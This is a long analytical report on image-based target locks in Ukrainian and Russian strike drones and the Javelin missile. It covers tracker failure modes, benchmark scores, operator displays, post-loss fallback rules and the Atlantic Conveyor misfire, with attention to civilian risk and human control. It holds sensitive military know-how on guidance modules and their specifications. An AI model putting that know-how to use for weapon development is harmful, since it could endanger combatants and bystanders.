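Another approach is to collect more pictures before the attack. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in western Ukraine in which an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car from every angle and passed the pictures to a small strike drone, which used them to find the car. Light rain blurred the strike drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually corrected its course and reached the car. With pictures from all sides, the software depends less on updating its description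 of the target during the flight, although the pictures show only how the car looked when the first drone flew past.

### Following pixels or following a vehicle

The trackers described so far work without classifying the target, so they can follow a tank, a window or a patch of mud. Another approach is to train software on labelled pictures to recognise certain kinds of object, then have it follow the one the pilot picked.

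In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, Azhnyuk says that The Fourth Law's newer software identifies a particular vehicle, tracks its boundaries and flies at the middle of it. With a lock on a "group of pixels", by contrast, the operator has to hope that those pixels stay near the vehicle's centre as the drone approaches. Azhnyuk says that tracking the vehicle itself is also why the software can follow it through shadow and tree lines. A shadow across a truck changes the brightness of most of its pixels, but the overall shape may still be recognisable.

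That advantage is plausible, and NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the company's autonomous drone. But the explanation comes from the person selling the software. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told The Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. The picture must also be detailed enough for targets to be recognised. *Robot war is delayed*, by Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, quotes a drone manufacturer who complained that FPV cameras were not good enough to recognise targets at 500 metres.

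The two methods also differ less than the sales pitch suggests. SiamFC and SAM 2 match more than brightness, and their features can survive many changes of light without any label for the object. A system that recognises trucks still has to work out which truck the pilot chose. If that truck passes behind some trees and two trucks come out, the label "truck" fits both, so the software has to do a tracker's job and tell them apart by position, direction of travel or some detail of appearance, such as a torn canvas cover. Recognition helps the software stay on a vehicle and find its edges, but by itself it cannot establish that this is the same vehicle as before.

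Recognition also works only for the kinds of object in the training data. Software trained on military vehicles may not help a pilot who wants to hit a particular doorway, whereas a patch tracker can at least try to follow it.

The categories also do not match the distinctions that matter most in deciding whether to attack. Bondar said that software in Ukraine could distinguish a tank from a human, but that nobody had solved the problem of distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. If a pilot marks a soldier in a group of people, the label "person" does not help the tracker distinguish the soldier from the others.

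### What the software stores

A lock generally contains one or more descriptions of how the target looks, its last position and size, and a measure of how well the current picture matches. It may also include an estimate of the target's movement and a label such as "vehicle". This data is enough to steer by, but it does not include the operator's reason for choosing the target.

Suppose two pilots lock onto the same van from the same angle. One has watched soldiers load it with artillery shells, while the other has mistaken it for a different van. Both trackers store the same data and steer their drones the same way. If the soldiers then unload the shells and a family gets in on the far side, the first pilot no longer has a reason to attack, but the lock does not change. A better tracker would follow the van more reliably for both pilots, including the one who chose it by mistake.

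A manufacturer could store a sharper picture or a more specific label, but the reason for an attack often comes from outside the picture, as it did when a surveillance report sent Lipa and Bober to the warehouses at Borysivka.

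## How a lock can end up on the wrong object

Both pilots in that example could assume the lock was still on the van. But even if a pilot marks the right vehicle, the lock may no longer be on it by the time the drone arrives.

A lock can fail through track drift, for example by sliding from a truck's cab to its tailgate and then to the hedge behind it. In a track swap, the lock jumps from the designated object to another one, such as the next truck in a column. In a loss, the tracker stops following anything because nothing in the picture matches its stored description well enough. In re-acquisition, the tracker resumes a lock after losing it, on the same object or a different one. Resuming on a different object has the same result as a swap, but with a gap in the middle.

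These faults can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In 2024, a Lancet drone turned away from an armoured vehicle and struck a pile of debris, and any of these faults could have been the cause.

### How the errors arise

Many errors begin when something passes between the camera and the target. In one of the videos that Videnović and colleagues used to compare trackers, SAM 2 follows a zebra in a herd until something partly covers it, then swaps to a different zebra. In another video, SAM 2 loses a bus when something hides it completely, and does not find it again when it comes back into view.

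On LaSOT, the collection of long videos, SAM 2 scored 70.0 percent overall, 69.3 percent on videos where the target was partly hidden, and 60.6 percent on videos where it was completely hidden. Partial hiding therefore lowers the score only slightly on average, so the trouble with the zebra probably came from the other zebras beside it.

Huang and colleagues warn that a brief error can also continue after its cause is gone if the tracker adds data from the wrong place to its description of the target.

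A tracker can switch to a look-alike even when the target is barely hidden. SAM 2 jumped from one fish to a similar fish that swam in front of it. Background can also resemble the target. The improved tracker DAM4SAM lost a white rabbit against an avalanche, a case the researchers thought would be hard for people too. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), on following one drone from another, reports that other drones and patterned backgrounds sometimes score as well as the true target, which occasionally leads to an "incorrect but visually plausible localization". Military targets are unusually easy to confuse because armies buy trucks by the thousand, paint them the same colour and drive them in columns.

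A tracker can also expand its lock from part of an object to the whole object. When someone marked a flamingo's head, SAM 2 tended to jump to the beak or spread to the entire bird, because it favours regions with clear edges. A lock on one window could spread to the whole wall in the same way, and the drone would then fly at the wall's centre.

Changes of size during the approach seem to matter less than one might expect. SAM 2 scored 69.5 percent on LaSOT videos in which the target's size varies, almost the same as its overall score, but only 62.9 where the viewpoint changes and 61.5 where the target has few pixels. DAM4SAM did better on all three, with 74.8, 73.6 and 69.2. An attack combines these difficulties. At designation the target may be tiny and the camera poor. If a truck is eight pixels long in the picture, an error of eight pixels puts the box on the truck parked behind it. The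 drone then dives, and sees the truck from above instead of from the side.

Getting closer helps in one respect, because neighbouring vehicles leave the picture as the target fills it. But if the lock has already switched to a neighbouring vehicle, the intended target leaves the picture instead.

### Why a swap is worse than a loss

When the tracker loses its target, the software has a measurement that shows something is wrong, so it can warn the operator, if the radio link still works, or follow whatever rule its designers chose for that situation. If the tracker instead switches to a similar truck, the score can stay high, the steering stays smooth, and the weapon flies at the second truck as accurately as it would have flown at the first. If the link has failed, nobody learns of the error before impact, and perhaps not afterwards.

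The operator's judgements about the enemy and bystanders applied only to the first truck. The second may be another army truck, which the operator would also have been willing to hit, or a civilian truck of the same make with a family beside it.

Drift usually endangers bystanders less than a swap does. An operator who checks for bystanders looks at the ground around the target as well as the target, so a weapon that drifts by two metres probably still lands somewhere the operator checked. A swap can send the weapon across a road, to a place the operator may not have checked.

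Losing the target is still dangerous, because a weapon travelling at speed will come down somewhere. Some swaps do give a warning, because software such as DAM4SAM can detect a close rival to the target shortly before the lock jumps. This warning means an error is likely soon, but once the lock has jumped and the right truck is out of view, there may be no rival left to detect.

### What the benchmarks show

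Trackers are usually measured by how much of the time they are on the target, which treats a swap and a loss as equally bad. *The First Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2023 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more useful breakdown. While the target is visible, a tracker can be on it, be on something else, or wrongly report that it is absent. While the target is out of view, a tracker can correctly report its absence or mark something anyway. The contest used 144 videos averaging about 2,000 frames, with 341 targets, of which 168 left the picture and returned at least once. The organisers published the targets' outlines for only the first frame of each video, so nobody could tune a tracker to the answers.

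*The VOTS2024 challenge results* (Kristan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 21 trackers on the same videos. Three of them show how differently trackers fail. All figures are percentages of frames.

| Tracker | Target visible: on it | Target visible: on something else | Target visible: wrongly reported absent | Target gone: correctly reported absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3_Track (the winner) | 88.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 78.1 |
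| tapall_ai | 71.2 | 4.0 | 24.9 | 89.4 |
| LoRAT | 78.4 | 20.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

For a weapon that nobody can call back, tapall_ai looks much safer than LoRAT. It was on the wrong thing in 4 percent of frames, against 20 percent for LoRAT, though it gave up on a visible target a quarter of the time. LoRAT is better by the usual measure because it is on the target more of the time. The 4 and 20 percent figures include both drift onto the background and swaps to another object, which the contest does not separate.

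LoRAT never correctly reported that a target had gone, and 10 of the 21 trackers did so in 1 percent of frames or fewer. In a weapon, a tracker like that would not report a loss when a tree hid the target. The lock would instead move to whatever looked most similar.

The winner's figures are good, and better than those of the 2023 winner, which followed the wrong thing in 6.6 percent of frames, according to Kristan and colleagues. But the median absence in these videos was 18 frames, well under a second at ordinary video speed. Newer tests are harder. *MOSEv2* (2025) presents 5,024 videos in which targets often disappear, with separate scores for when the target is gone and after it returns. The score for returns leaves out the target's first continuous appearance, when tracking is easiest.

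The gap between the two scores is large. *VOS-Agent* (2026), a report from a contest on these videos, lists one entry that scored 79.1 out of 100 while the target was gone and 34.9 after it came back, and another that scored 81.6 and 26.9. A year earlier, SAM 2 had scored 64.5 and 27.1 on a different part of the collection, according to *2nd Place Report of MOSEv2 Challenge 2025* (2025). This rough comparison suggests that trackers have become better at recognising that a target has gone, but have improved less at finding it again. A low score after a return can mean that the tracker found nothing, drew a poor outline around the right object or found the wrong object, and only the last of these would send a weapon to the wrong place with a good lock.

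Similar-looking objects are often in view when a tracker loses sight of its target. *TPT-Bench* (2025) tests software that lets a robot follow one person through crowds. While that person was out of sight, the robot's sensor had an average of 9.6 similar people in view, and sometimes more than 20. A tracker that has to choose somebody in that situation will choose the wrong person.

In tests from the air, the result also depends on how long the target stays hidden. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes software that follows many vehicles at once from a drone and gives each a number. In five examples chosen for the paper, four vehicles kept their numbers after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof. The fifth was out of sight for 50 frames and had a new number when it reappeared. In a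 video of three vehicles driving under a bridge, four of the six trackers gave one of the vehicles a new number. Trackers that rely on movement tend to fail here because the vehicle reappears some distance from where they predicted.

If the software gives a returning truck a new number, the weapon loses its lock on that truck. For a weapon, this would be a safer failure than giving the old number to a different truck, which would move the lock to the wrong target.

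Small computers make this harder. Videnović and colleagues also tested EdgeTAM, a version of SAM 2 that runs at 15 frames per second on an iPhone. On their 180 videos full of look-alikes, which average 1,500 frames, EdgeTAM was on the target in 82.1 percent of frames, and in 85.8 percent with their improved memory. The full-size DAM4SAM was on the target in 94.4 percent.

### What civilian tests leave out

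The most obvious gap is that standard collections of drone video contain few cases where the target is hidden, although trees and buildings often hide targets in flight. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026) points this out and compensates by moving artificial shapes, such as rectangles, across the target. This tests whether a tracker survives an interruption, but not whether it would confuse the target with a similar object, such as another truck. *CosFly-VLA* (2026) similarly says that research on drones that steer themselves after a target has not, until now, made disappearance and re-acquisition the main focus of training or testing.

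A weapon steers by its tracker, so after a swap it turns its camera towards the wrong truck, and the right one may leave the picture. Tests on recorded video don't reproduce this, because the tracker's mistakes can't change what the camera filmed. A tracker that recovers in a recorded test because both trucks stay in view might not recover in flight.

Some of the best contest entries also do things that a weapon cannot. *Report of the 5th PVUW Challenge* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a third-placed system that tracks the target using clear views found by searching the rest of the video, including frames that a drone in flight would not have recorded yet. Many tests also give the software unlimited time to process each frame. On one set of 62 videos, DAM4SAM's main score fell from 0.753 to 0.635 when new frames arrived at 20 per second whether or not it had finished the last one,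 even though it was running on a data-centre processor. *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate real-time contest added to the series.

The people in these videos are not trying to avoid an attack, and nobody in them gets hurt. A benchmark gives the same penalty whether the lock jumps to a bush, another army truck or an ambulance, even though the difference between those is most of what matters for human control.

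Combat can also be easier than the tests. Researchers picked many of these videos because they are difficult, and the videos typically last around a minute. A drone that locks onto a lone tank in an open field from 300 metres away may need to track it for only a few seconds, with nothing similar in sight. The benchmarks are good evidence about which situations cause errors, but the error rate in an attack could be higher or lower than in the tests.

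### How the risk adds up over a flight

A made-up rate can still show how much the length of the flight matters. Suppose that in every second there is a 1 percent chance that the lock swaps to another object. The chance that it is still on the chosen object is 99 percent after one second, 99 percent of 99 percent after two, and so on. If the risk is spread evenly within each second as well, the chance after t seconds is

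P(t) = exp(−0.01t)

where exp is the exponential function. This gives about 86 percent after 15 seconds and 55 percent after 60.

The formula assumes that the lock starts on the right object, that the risk is the same every second regardless of what happened before, that the lock never swaps back, and that nobody corrects it. The 1 percent is not a measured value. It can't be taken from the contest results either, because they give a share of frames, which depends on when swaps happen as well as how often. One swap can spoil most of a long video's frames if it happens near the start, but hardly any if it happens near the end.

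The assumption of a constant risk is the least realistic. Swaps happen mainly when something hides the target or a look-alike comes close, so the risk is bunched at those moments. The formula can allow for this by adding up the risk second by second:

P = exp(−(sum of the risks in each second))

Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent per second while the target is in clear view and 7 percent per second while trees hide it. A 15-second flight with two seconds of trees has a total risk of 13 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.07 = 0.153, which again gives about an 86 percent chance that the lock stays on the target. Over the same 15 seconds, the chance is 98.5 percent with no trees and 75 percent with four seconds of trees. An average rate would therefore be misleading for almost every individual attack, and a pilot who can see a tree line between the drone and the target can judge the risk better from that than from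 the average.

It also matters when the truck is hidden. If the pilot still has a picture when the truck comes out from the trees, they can check that the crosshairs are on the same truck, and the calculation starts again from there. If the link fails before the truck reaches the trees, all of the risk falls within the period when the pilot can't check. A short unsupervised period that includes one tree line can therefore be worse than a long one over open ground.

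### The Atlantic Conveyor

The classic case of a weapon acquiring a new target is from the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine navy pilots fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible. The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a 212-metre container ship loaded with helicopters and stores, and twelve people aboard died.

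An Exocet locks on after launch. It flies towards the target's expected position with its radar seeker off, then switches the seeker on and searches for a suitably large ship. The area the seeker can search when it switches on is called its acquisition basket, and it might lock onto any ship inside that area. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W* (1983), the British government told parliament that the ships had fired chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar, and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" but locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area.

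A former officer of the ship later pieced together a more detailed account from ships' logs, the inquiry's report and witnesses. According to Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, the pilots picked the largest of three ships on their radar, which was probably Hermes. They fired from within 30 miles, and the missiles covered about ten miles a minute, so they flew for two or three minutes with no further input from the pilots. About five miles from Hermes's expected position, the seekers switched on and probably locked briefly onto chaff. When the missiles came out of the chaff cloud, they lost that lock and searched again. Hermes was ahead of them, bow-on, and so was the Atlantic Conveyor, side-on. At least one missile's seeker registered the container ship as the larger target, and the missile turned towards it. A lookout on Hermes saw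 a missile come straight at the carrier and then veer off.

In earlier British accounts, Hermes was never in danger. The government's wording also fits a simpler explanation, that the seekers locked onto the wrong ship at their first attempt. Brooks's version, in which the seekers acquired a lock, lost it and then acquired a new one, fits the witness accounts better, but what they were following at each moment is inferred from the missiles' movements and what the ships' radar operators detected.

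If Brooks is right, the pilots and the missiles used much the same rule, which was to go for the biggest ship. The pilots picked Hermes when both large ships showed the same side to their radar. A few minutes later, all that remained of that decision was a preference for large ships near a certain spot, and the missiles, from a different angle, picked the Atlantic Conveyor. The container ship was side-on because Hermes had ordered it to turn that way. Brooks suggests that somebody under great pressure may have given a compass heading instead of an angle of turn.

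The result still suited Argentina, and the commander of the British land forces called it the most serious loss of the war. An attacker could accept a missile that selected a new target on its own in the middle of a naval task force, because almost anything it might find there belonged to the enemy. The same behaviour would be much harder to defend on a road used by both armies and civilians.

### What a weapon can do after losing its lock

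A weapon's designers must decide in advance what it does if it loses its lock. It can search again, continue to the target's last known position, or turn away or disarm itself.

Searching again gives the best chance of hitting something, but the wider the search and the less evidence the software requires, the more likely it is to lock onto something the operator didn't choose. The Exocets searched across a whole group of ships and, according to Brooks, used little more than size to identify a target. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter tracker, which placed second in a contest. When a frame is doubtful, it follows several possibilities at once, including that the target is absent, and returns to normal tracking only when evidence over several frames has confirmed one of them. It also keeps the picture from the original designation for comparison. In a weapon, that would tie the new lock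 to something the operator marked, although two identical trucks would both match.

*Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) describes a small civilian quadcopter that flies around obstacles to get its target back in view. In one test, while following a person in black, it ignored a person in red, even when only the person in red was visible. The different colours made the two people fairly easy to tell apart, but soldiers in a unit dress alike. One of the older systems it was compared with stopped when the target stayed hidden for a long time. That is sensible for a quadcopter, which can hover, but a missile cannot stop and wait.

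A weapon that continues to the target's last known position goes to the place the operator chose. For a building or a parked vehicle, this works as well as following the object. But a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres in five seconds, and the weapon then hits whatever is on the stretch of road the truck has left. The software can aim ahead of a moving target instead, but such predictions can quickly go wrong, as with the vehicles under the bridge. The operator has at least looked recently at the last known position, while a fresh search might end somewhere the operator has not.

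Turning away or disarming is the only one of these responses that avoids a deliberate strike on something nobody chose. It also has the greatest military drawback, because it ends the attack just when the target has reached cover. False alarms would end other attacks too. A tracker like tapall_ai, which reported a visible target as absent in a quarter of frames, would break off many good attacks unless the designers added a delay. A weapon that turns away also still comes down somewhere with explosives aboard. This option is easier to accept with a cheap drone, when the crew has another one ready, than with an expensive missile fired at a tank that is about to shoot back.

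If the target cannot move, flying on to its last known position respects the operator's choice well enough. If it can move, the option closest to that choice is a short, narrow search, after which the weapon turns away if it has found no convincing match. A wide search with a low standard of proof amounts to letting the weapon pick a new target.

These rules take effect only when the software detects that it has lost the target. After a swap, the software has a strong match and doesn't apply any of them, so even a weapon with the most cautious rule would fly into the wrong truck.

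## What the operator sees: track gates and lock indicators

The operator cannot inspect the tracker's stored data, so the display is their only evidence of what the software has taken as the target. The display usually combines live video with a track gate, the brackets or box that mark the image region the tracker is following. Lights, words or numbers around the picture show the weapon's state. An operator watching the video might notice that the lock has jumped to the wrong truck, even when the software has detected no error.

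### How a Javelin gunner checks the lock

The U.S. Army's manual for Javelin gunners (2013) describes the procedure. The gunner looks through an eyepiece at a small screen in the launch unit, the reusable part of the weapon that holds the sights. The search begins in a wide thermal view at 4x magnification. When something appears, the gunner switches to a narrower 9x view and works out whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier, and whose it is. The last question is a separate step in the manual because enemies and allies may use the same vehicles.

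The Javelin's seeker can stay switched off until this point. The gunner then activates the seeker by squeezing a trigger on the left handgrip and waits about ten seconds while it cools. The screen changes to the seeker's picture, with four flashing corner brackets called track gates. The flashing means the seeker is working but has not locked onto anything.

The gunner moves the gates in or out until they fit closely around the target, then squeezes and holds the left trigger again to command the lock. Crosshairs appear and flash. Once the seeker has locked on, the gates and crosshairs become steady. The manual has a separate step for checking the gates and crosshairs before the gunner pulls the right trigger to fire. If the gates are too large or too small, the gunner should break the lock, refit them and try again.

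The track gates form a rectangle that the gunner has to fit to suit the tracker, so they do not always enclose the whole target. On a tank seen from the side, they should enclose the hull and leave out the turret. If the tank is partly behind a rise, they should enclose only the visible part, but if dust or smoke obscures the target, the gunner should try to enclose all of it.

The launch unit and the missile have separate thermal cameras. With only the launch unit's sight, the gunner would have to trust that the missile had locked onto the intended tank. When the screen shows the seeker's picture, the gunner can see the gates on the same image the tracker is using. The picture reaches the screen through a connector between the missile's tube and the launch unit, so it does not depend on a radio link.

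Switching from the launch unit's view to the seeker's can still cause a mistake. The gunner identifies a tank in the launch unit's sharper picture and then has to find it again in the seeker's picture, which covers only a small area. This is easy with one tank in a field, but with four similar tanks in a row, a gunner could identify the second and fit the gates around the third. The gates would still become steady as usual.

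Haste makes such a mistake more likely. The launch unit's thermal sight takes two and a half to three and a half minutes to cool, so the manual has a quicker daytime procedure for gunners who cannot wait. They must then identify the target in a daylight view with less than half the magnification, or in the seeker's picture. This procedure still includes the check of gates and crosshairs, but the gunner may have little time for it. In a town, a vehicle crossing a street may be in view for only 10 to 15 seconds. If the gunner activates the seeker on first seeing the vehicle, the seeker takes about ten of those seconds to cool, leaving five at most to fit the gates, lock, check and fire.

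### What a drone pilot sees

An FPV pilot also designates the target in video from the weapon itself, but receives that video by radio. Many of these drones still use analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution, according to CSIS. The tracking software works directly from the onboard camera, so the pilot who is supposed to check it may be working from a worse and later picture. Jamming, the main reason for handing over to the software, also degrades the video the pilot uses to check what the software is doing.

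The VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, shows an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen to help the pilot identify the target. Enlargement makes a small object easier to see but cannot add detail the camera didn't capture. The screen also shows the strength of the radio signal and its ratio to background noise. A ratio near or below zero means that jamming is heavily disrupting the link. These numbers describe the radio rather than the target, but they help with human control because a pilot who sees the ratio falling knows that only a few seconds may remain to check the lock or call off the attack.

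The module that The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS draws its red square when the pilot flips the switch that hands over steering. A Javelin gunner fits the gates by hand, whereas this module uses a neural network to find the target's edges and keep adjusting them during the approach. This saves the pilot time, but the software then determines how much of the picture belongs to the target. If it treats a truck and the car parked against it as one object, the pilot can discover this only from the square, after the drone has begun its attack.

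On a more recent drone with the company's guidance, the operator can designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away, according to DroneXL (2026). At that distance, a truck looks two-fifths as wide as it does at 400 metres through the same camera. The operator sees less detail when designating the target but has more time to watch the lock during the approach, if the link holds.

The company's TFL-1 module has three colour-coded modes, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Green is for manual tracking, red for AI targeting, and blue for a neural-network mode tuned for armoured targets. Going by this description, blue indicates only which mode the module is in, but a pilot under stress could take it to mean that the software has recognised an armoured vehicle.

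The same colour can also have opposite meanings on different weapons. On a Javelin, a green light means a function is working, and a red one means a fault, an emergency or a nearly empty battery. On the drone that WhoWhatWhy saw near Kyiv, the marker went from green to red as the attack began. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* describes footage in which people's silhouettes are green and one turns red once the drone starts tracking that person. A soldier who moves from the missile to such a drone has to learn that red can mean the system is working.

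Some displays use words instead. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian drone that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. After 56 seconds, a message appeared that the drone was awaiting confirmation of the target. Six seconds later, the drone had locked on and the text had changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The pilot may have recognised the target well before the prompt, so the six seconds do not show how long the decision took. "Attacking" describes what the drone is doing, and would presumably also appear if the drone had locked onto the wrong object.

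### Three meanings of a lock indicator

When the gates steady or a red square appears, the operator could take this to mean that the software has a lock, that the lock is good, or that the lock is on the object they intended.

The first meaning is the easiest for a display to show correctly, because it concerns only the state of the software. Steady gates on a Javelin and the red square on The Fourth Law's display both show that the seeker has locked on.

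A good lock is one the tracker is likely to keep on whatever it is following. Javelin gunners judge this by eye, from how closely the gates fit. A display could also show a number, such as the peak-to-sidelobe ratio that Bolme and colleagues used to detect a failing track. CSIS describes readings for the VGI-9's radio link but none for the quality of its lock. A lock-quality reading would help with drift or loss but much less with a swap, when a high number might make the pilot more confident about attacking the wrong truck.

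None of the indicators described here shows that the lock is on the object the operator meant, because the software's only record of that object is the designation itself. The Javelin manual lists 14 status lights around the screen, covering things such as the selected view, flight path, batteries, cooling and faults. None of them concerns the target's identity, so the gunner has to judge that from the picture inside the gates.

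A sharper picture can therefore do more for human control than another indicator. Designers could also display the image from the moment of designation beside the live one, so that the operator could compare them. This would reveal some cases where the tracker had switched to another object, but not a switch between two identical trucks, and it would not correct an operator who had marked the wrong vehicle.

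### A vehicle with a person beside it

Suppose a Javelin gunner fits the gates around a truck while someone is standing against the driver's door. In a thermal image, the truck and the person can merge into one bright shape. The gates fit closely and hold steady. The software has a lock, which may be a good one, but the gunner cannot tell whether the tracker is following the truck, the person or their combined shape. As long as neither moves, the display could look the same in all three cases.

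If the person walks away and the gates stay on the truck, the gunner has good evidence that the tracker is following the truck. A Javelin gunner can wait for this evidence before firing, but the seeker's battery and coolant last only four minutes. If a drone's software locks on and dives in a single step, the drone is already attacking when the evidence appears, and the pilot sees it only if the link holds.

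If the gates around a truck also enclose a person near it, the gunner could tighten them until the person is outside. That may give a better lock, but the person is in just as much danger, because the gates mark what the tracker follows, not the area the explosion will reach. The tighter box might even draw the gunner's attention away from the person. The gates also look the same whether the person is a soldier or a farmer asking the driver a question. If the person's presence ought to stop the attack, the gunner has to notice them in the picture and have some idea of who they are.

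### Whether operators notice a wrong lock

The public results for the Javelin and TFL-1 do not measure how many operators notice, or how quickly, when the lock slides off the target or jumps to a neighbouring vehicle, so the evidence is indirect. A direct experiment would show trained operators realistic video in which this sometimes happens and record both measures.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, observed two Army tests of the Javelin's new launch unit in 2023, one in Alaska in March and one in Arizona in August. Soldiers used either the old or the new unit, both with existing missiles. Those with the new unit did as well or better at engaging targets, by day and by night, and gunners preferred its sharper cameras. The public summary does not include how often gunners locked onto the wrong thing or how often they caught the mistake. Further details are in a classified annex. The new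 cameras may help gunners more with recognising a target than with checking a lock, because the seeker's picture still comes from the camera in the missile.

UAS Vision reports that TFL-1 scored 10 hits in 10 trial launches and succeeded in about half of one brigade's first 20 combat uses. With only 20 uses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The figures also do not separate the causes of failure. A pilot may have overlooked a wrong lock or seen it too late to correct it, or the lock may have been good but the drone failed for another reason.

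A soldier who took part in trials of the module said that "we immediately saw it could track a moving target from 400 meters", according to RBC-Ukraine, which drew on reporting by Le Monde. So an operator can at least see on the screen that a tracker is following a vehicle. But soldiers in a trial are looking for that, while a pilot in combat has to notice an occasional bad lock among many that look fine, and may be watching a second drone as well.

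An American Javelin gunner starts with a two-week course that ends in a skills test, should practise engaging targets at least monthly, and repeats the full test every quarter. By contrast, new operators can reportedly learn TFL-1 in about ten seconds, while CSIS gives a range of 30 minutes to a day for drones with autonomous features. Ten seconds may be enough to learn which switch to flip, but not to practise spotting a lock that has slipped. Pilots who fly combat missions every day may learn that skill on the job, where they probably see far more bad video than a course could show them.

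There is also some evidence from combat that people miss important things in live video. The Air Force's inspector general found that the Americans involved in the Kabul strike of August 2021 failed to notice a child near the target before the strike. That error concerned a bystander, not a lock, so it is only a rough guide to lock errors. If a lock switches between two similar trucks, the error may be harder to notice, because the only visible sign could be a brief jump of the box from one truck to the other.

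## Terminal-guidance modules on Ukrainian and Russian drones

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module, the TFL-1, that adds a target lock to an FPV drone for $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical drone, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. At that price, an army can afford to fit the module to drones it expects to lose by the thousand. It is harder to establish how well the modules work in combat, because most of the figures come from manufacturers or interviews.

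### How the lock reached cheap drones

Russia had the technology first, on the Lancet attack drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) gives a common estimate of about $50,000 per Lancet. The Institute for the Study of War dates the first Russian use of image-based locks to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. The lock soon proved faulty, and by February 2024 Western experts were questioning how much of the attack it automated. That month a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent.

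The first videos of Ukrainian FPV drones finishing an attack after losing contact with the pilot appeared in early 2024, according to Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, writing for the Ukrainian defence news project Oboronka. In *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, Kohanets also dates the arrival of tools that allow this on FPV drones to early 2024.

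Terminal-guidance modules remained rare for the rest of that year. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a deputy defence minister said that several dozen Ukrainian systems were on the market and that troops were using them selectively, in special operations. One supplier, NORDA Dynamics, had sold over 15,000 copies of its targeting software, while Ukraine said it could build 4 million drones a year.

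Volume production began in 2025. Pilots started flying with TFL-1 in March, according to DroneXL. In September the large manufacturer Vyriy made the module standard on its Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used drones at the front, according to Litnarovych. By the end of the year NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules, The New York Times reported. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, by the Australian Army Research Centre's figures, so NORDA's modules would have equipped about a week's worth.

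By July 2026, Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules alone, DroneXL reported. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, or about 670,000 a month. The share of drones with a lock is uncertain, because factories may produce fewer drones than they have capacity for and other companies also make modules. Zhluktenko's description of it in August 2026 as a "considerable share" seems fair. That is less than Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, predicted in September 2025, when he said most frontline drones would have such systems within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

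Lock-on has also spread to drones that fly much further. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a drone in the $500 class with terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 kilometres away. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described long-range strike drones that switch from manual to automatic control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). A year earlier, CSIS had found that the Lyutyi, one of the best known long-range strike drones, still relied mainly on manual control for its final approach.

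### What the pilot can do before and after the lock

With all the Ukrainian modules below, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target and designates it. The modules differ in how far away the pilot can designate the target and in what the pilot can change afterwards.

| Module or drone | Distance at designation | Moving targets | After the lock, while the link holds |
|---|---|---|---|
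| VGI-9 | no single figure | up to 80 km/h | small corrections; return to manual control |
| Underdog | 400 m at first, 2,000 m by summer 2025 | yes | return to manual control |
| TAF's Last Mile | 500 m, or 150 m if the target is moving | up to 60 km/h | corrections; cancellation |
| Kolibri 10 Advance with TFL-1 | 1,000 m | up to 80 km/h | new aim point; corrections |

Most of these specifications come from the makers, and conditions at the front may be harder. In the Underdog test in which Janusz repeatedly chased a black SUV, the car was alone and moving fairly slowly in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way.

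VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting. After lock-on, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path with the control stick, for instance towards the thinnest armour on a tank. But Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, told Oboronka that one drawback of guidance modules was that operators could not direct the drone to a specific point. The two accounts may be compatible, since the pilot can make corrections only while the link lasts.

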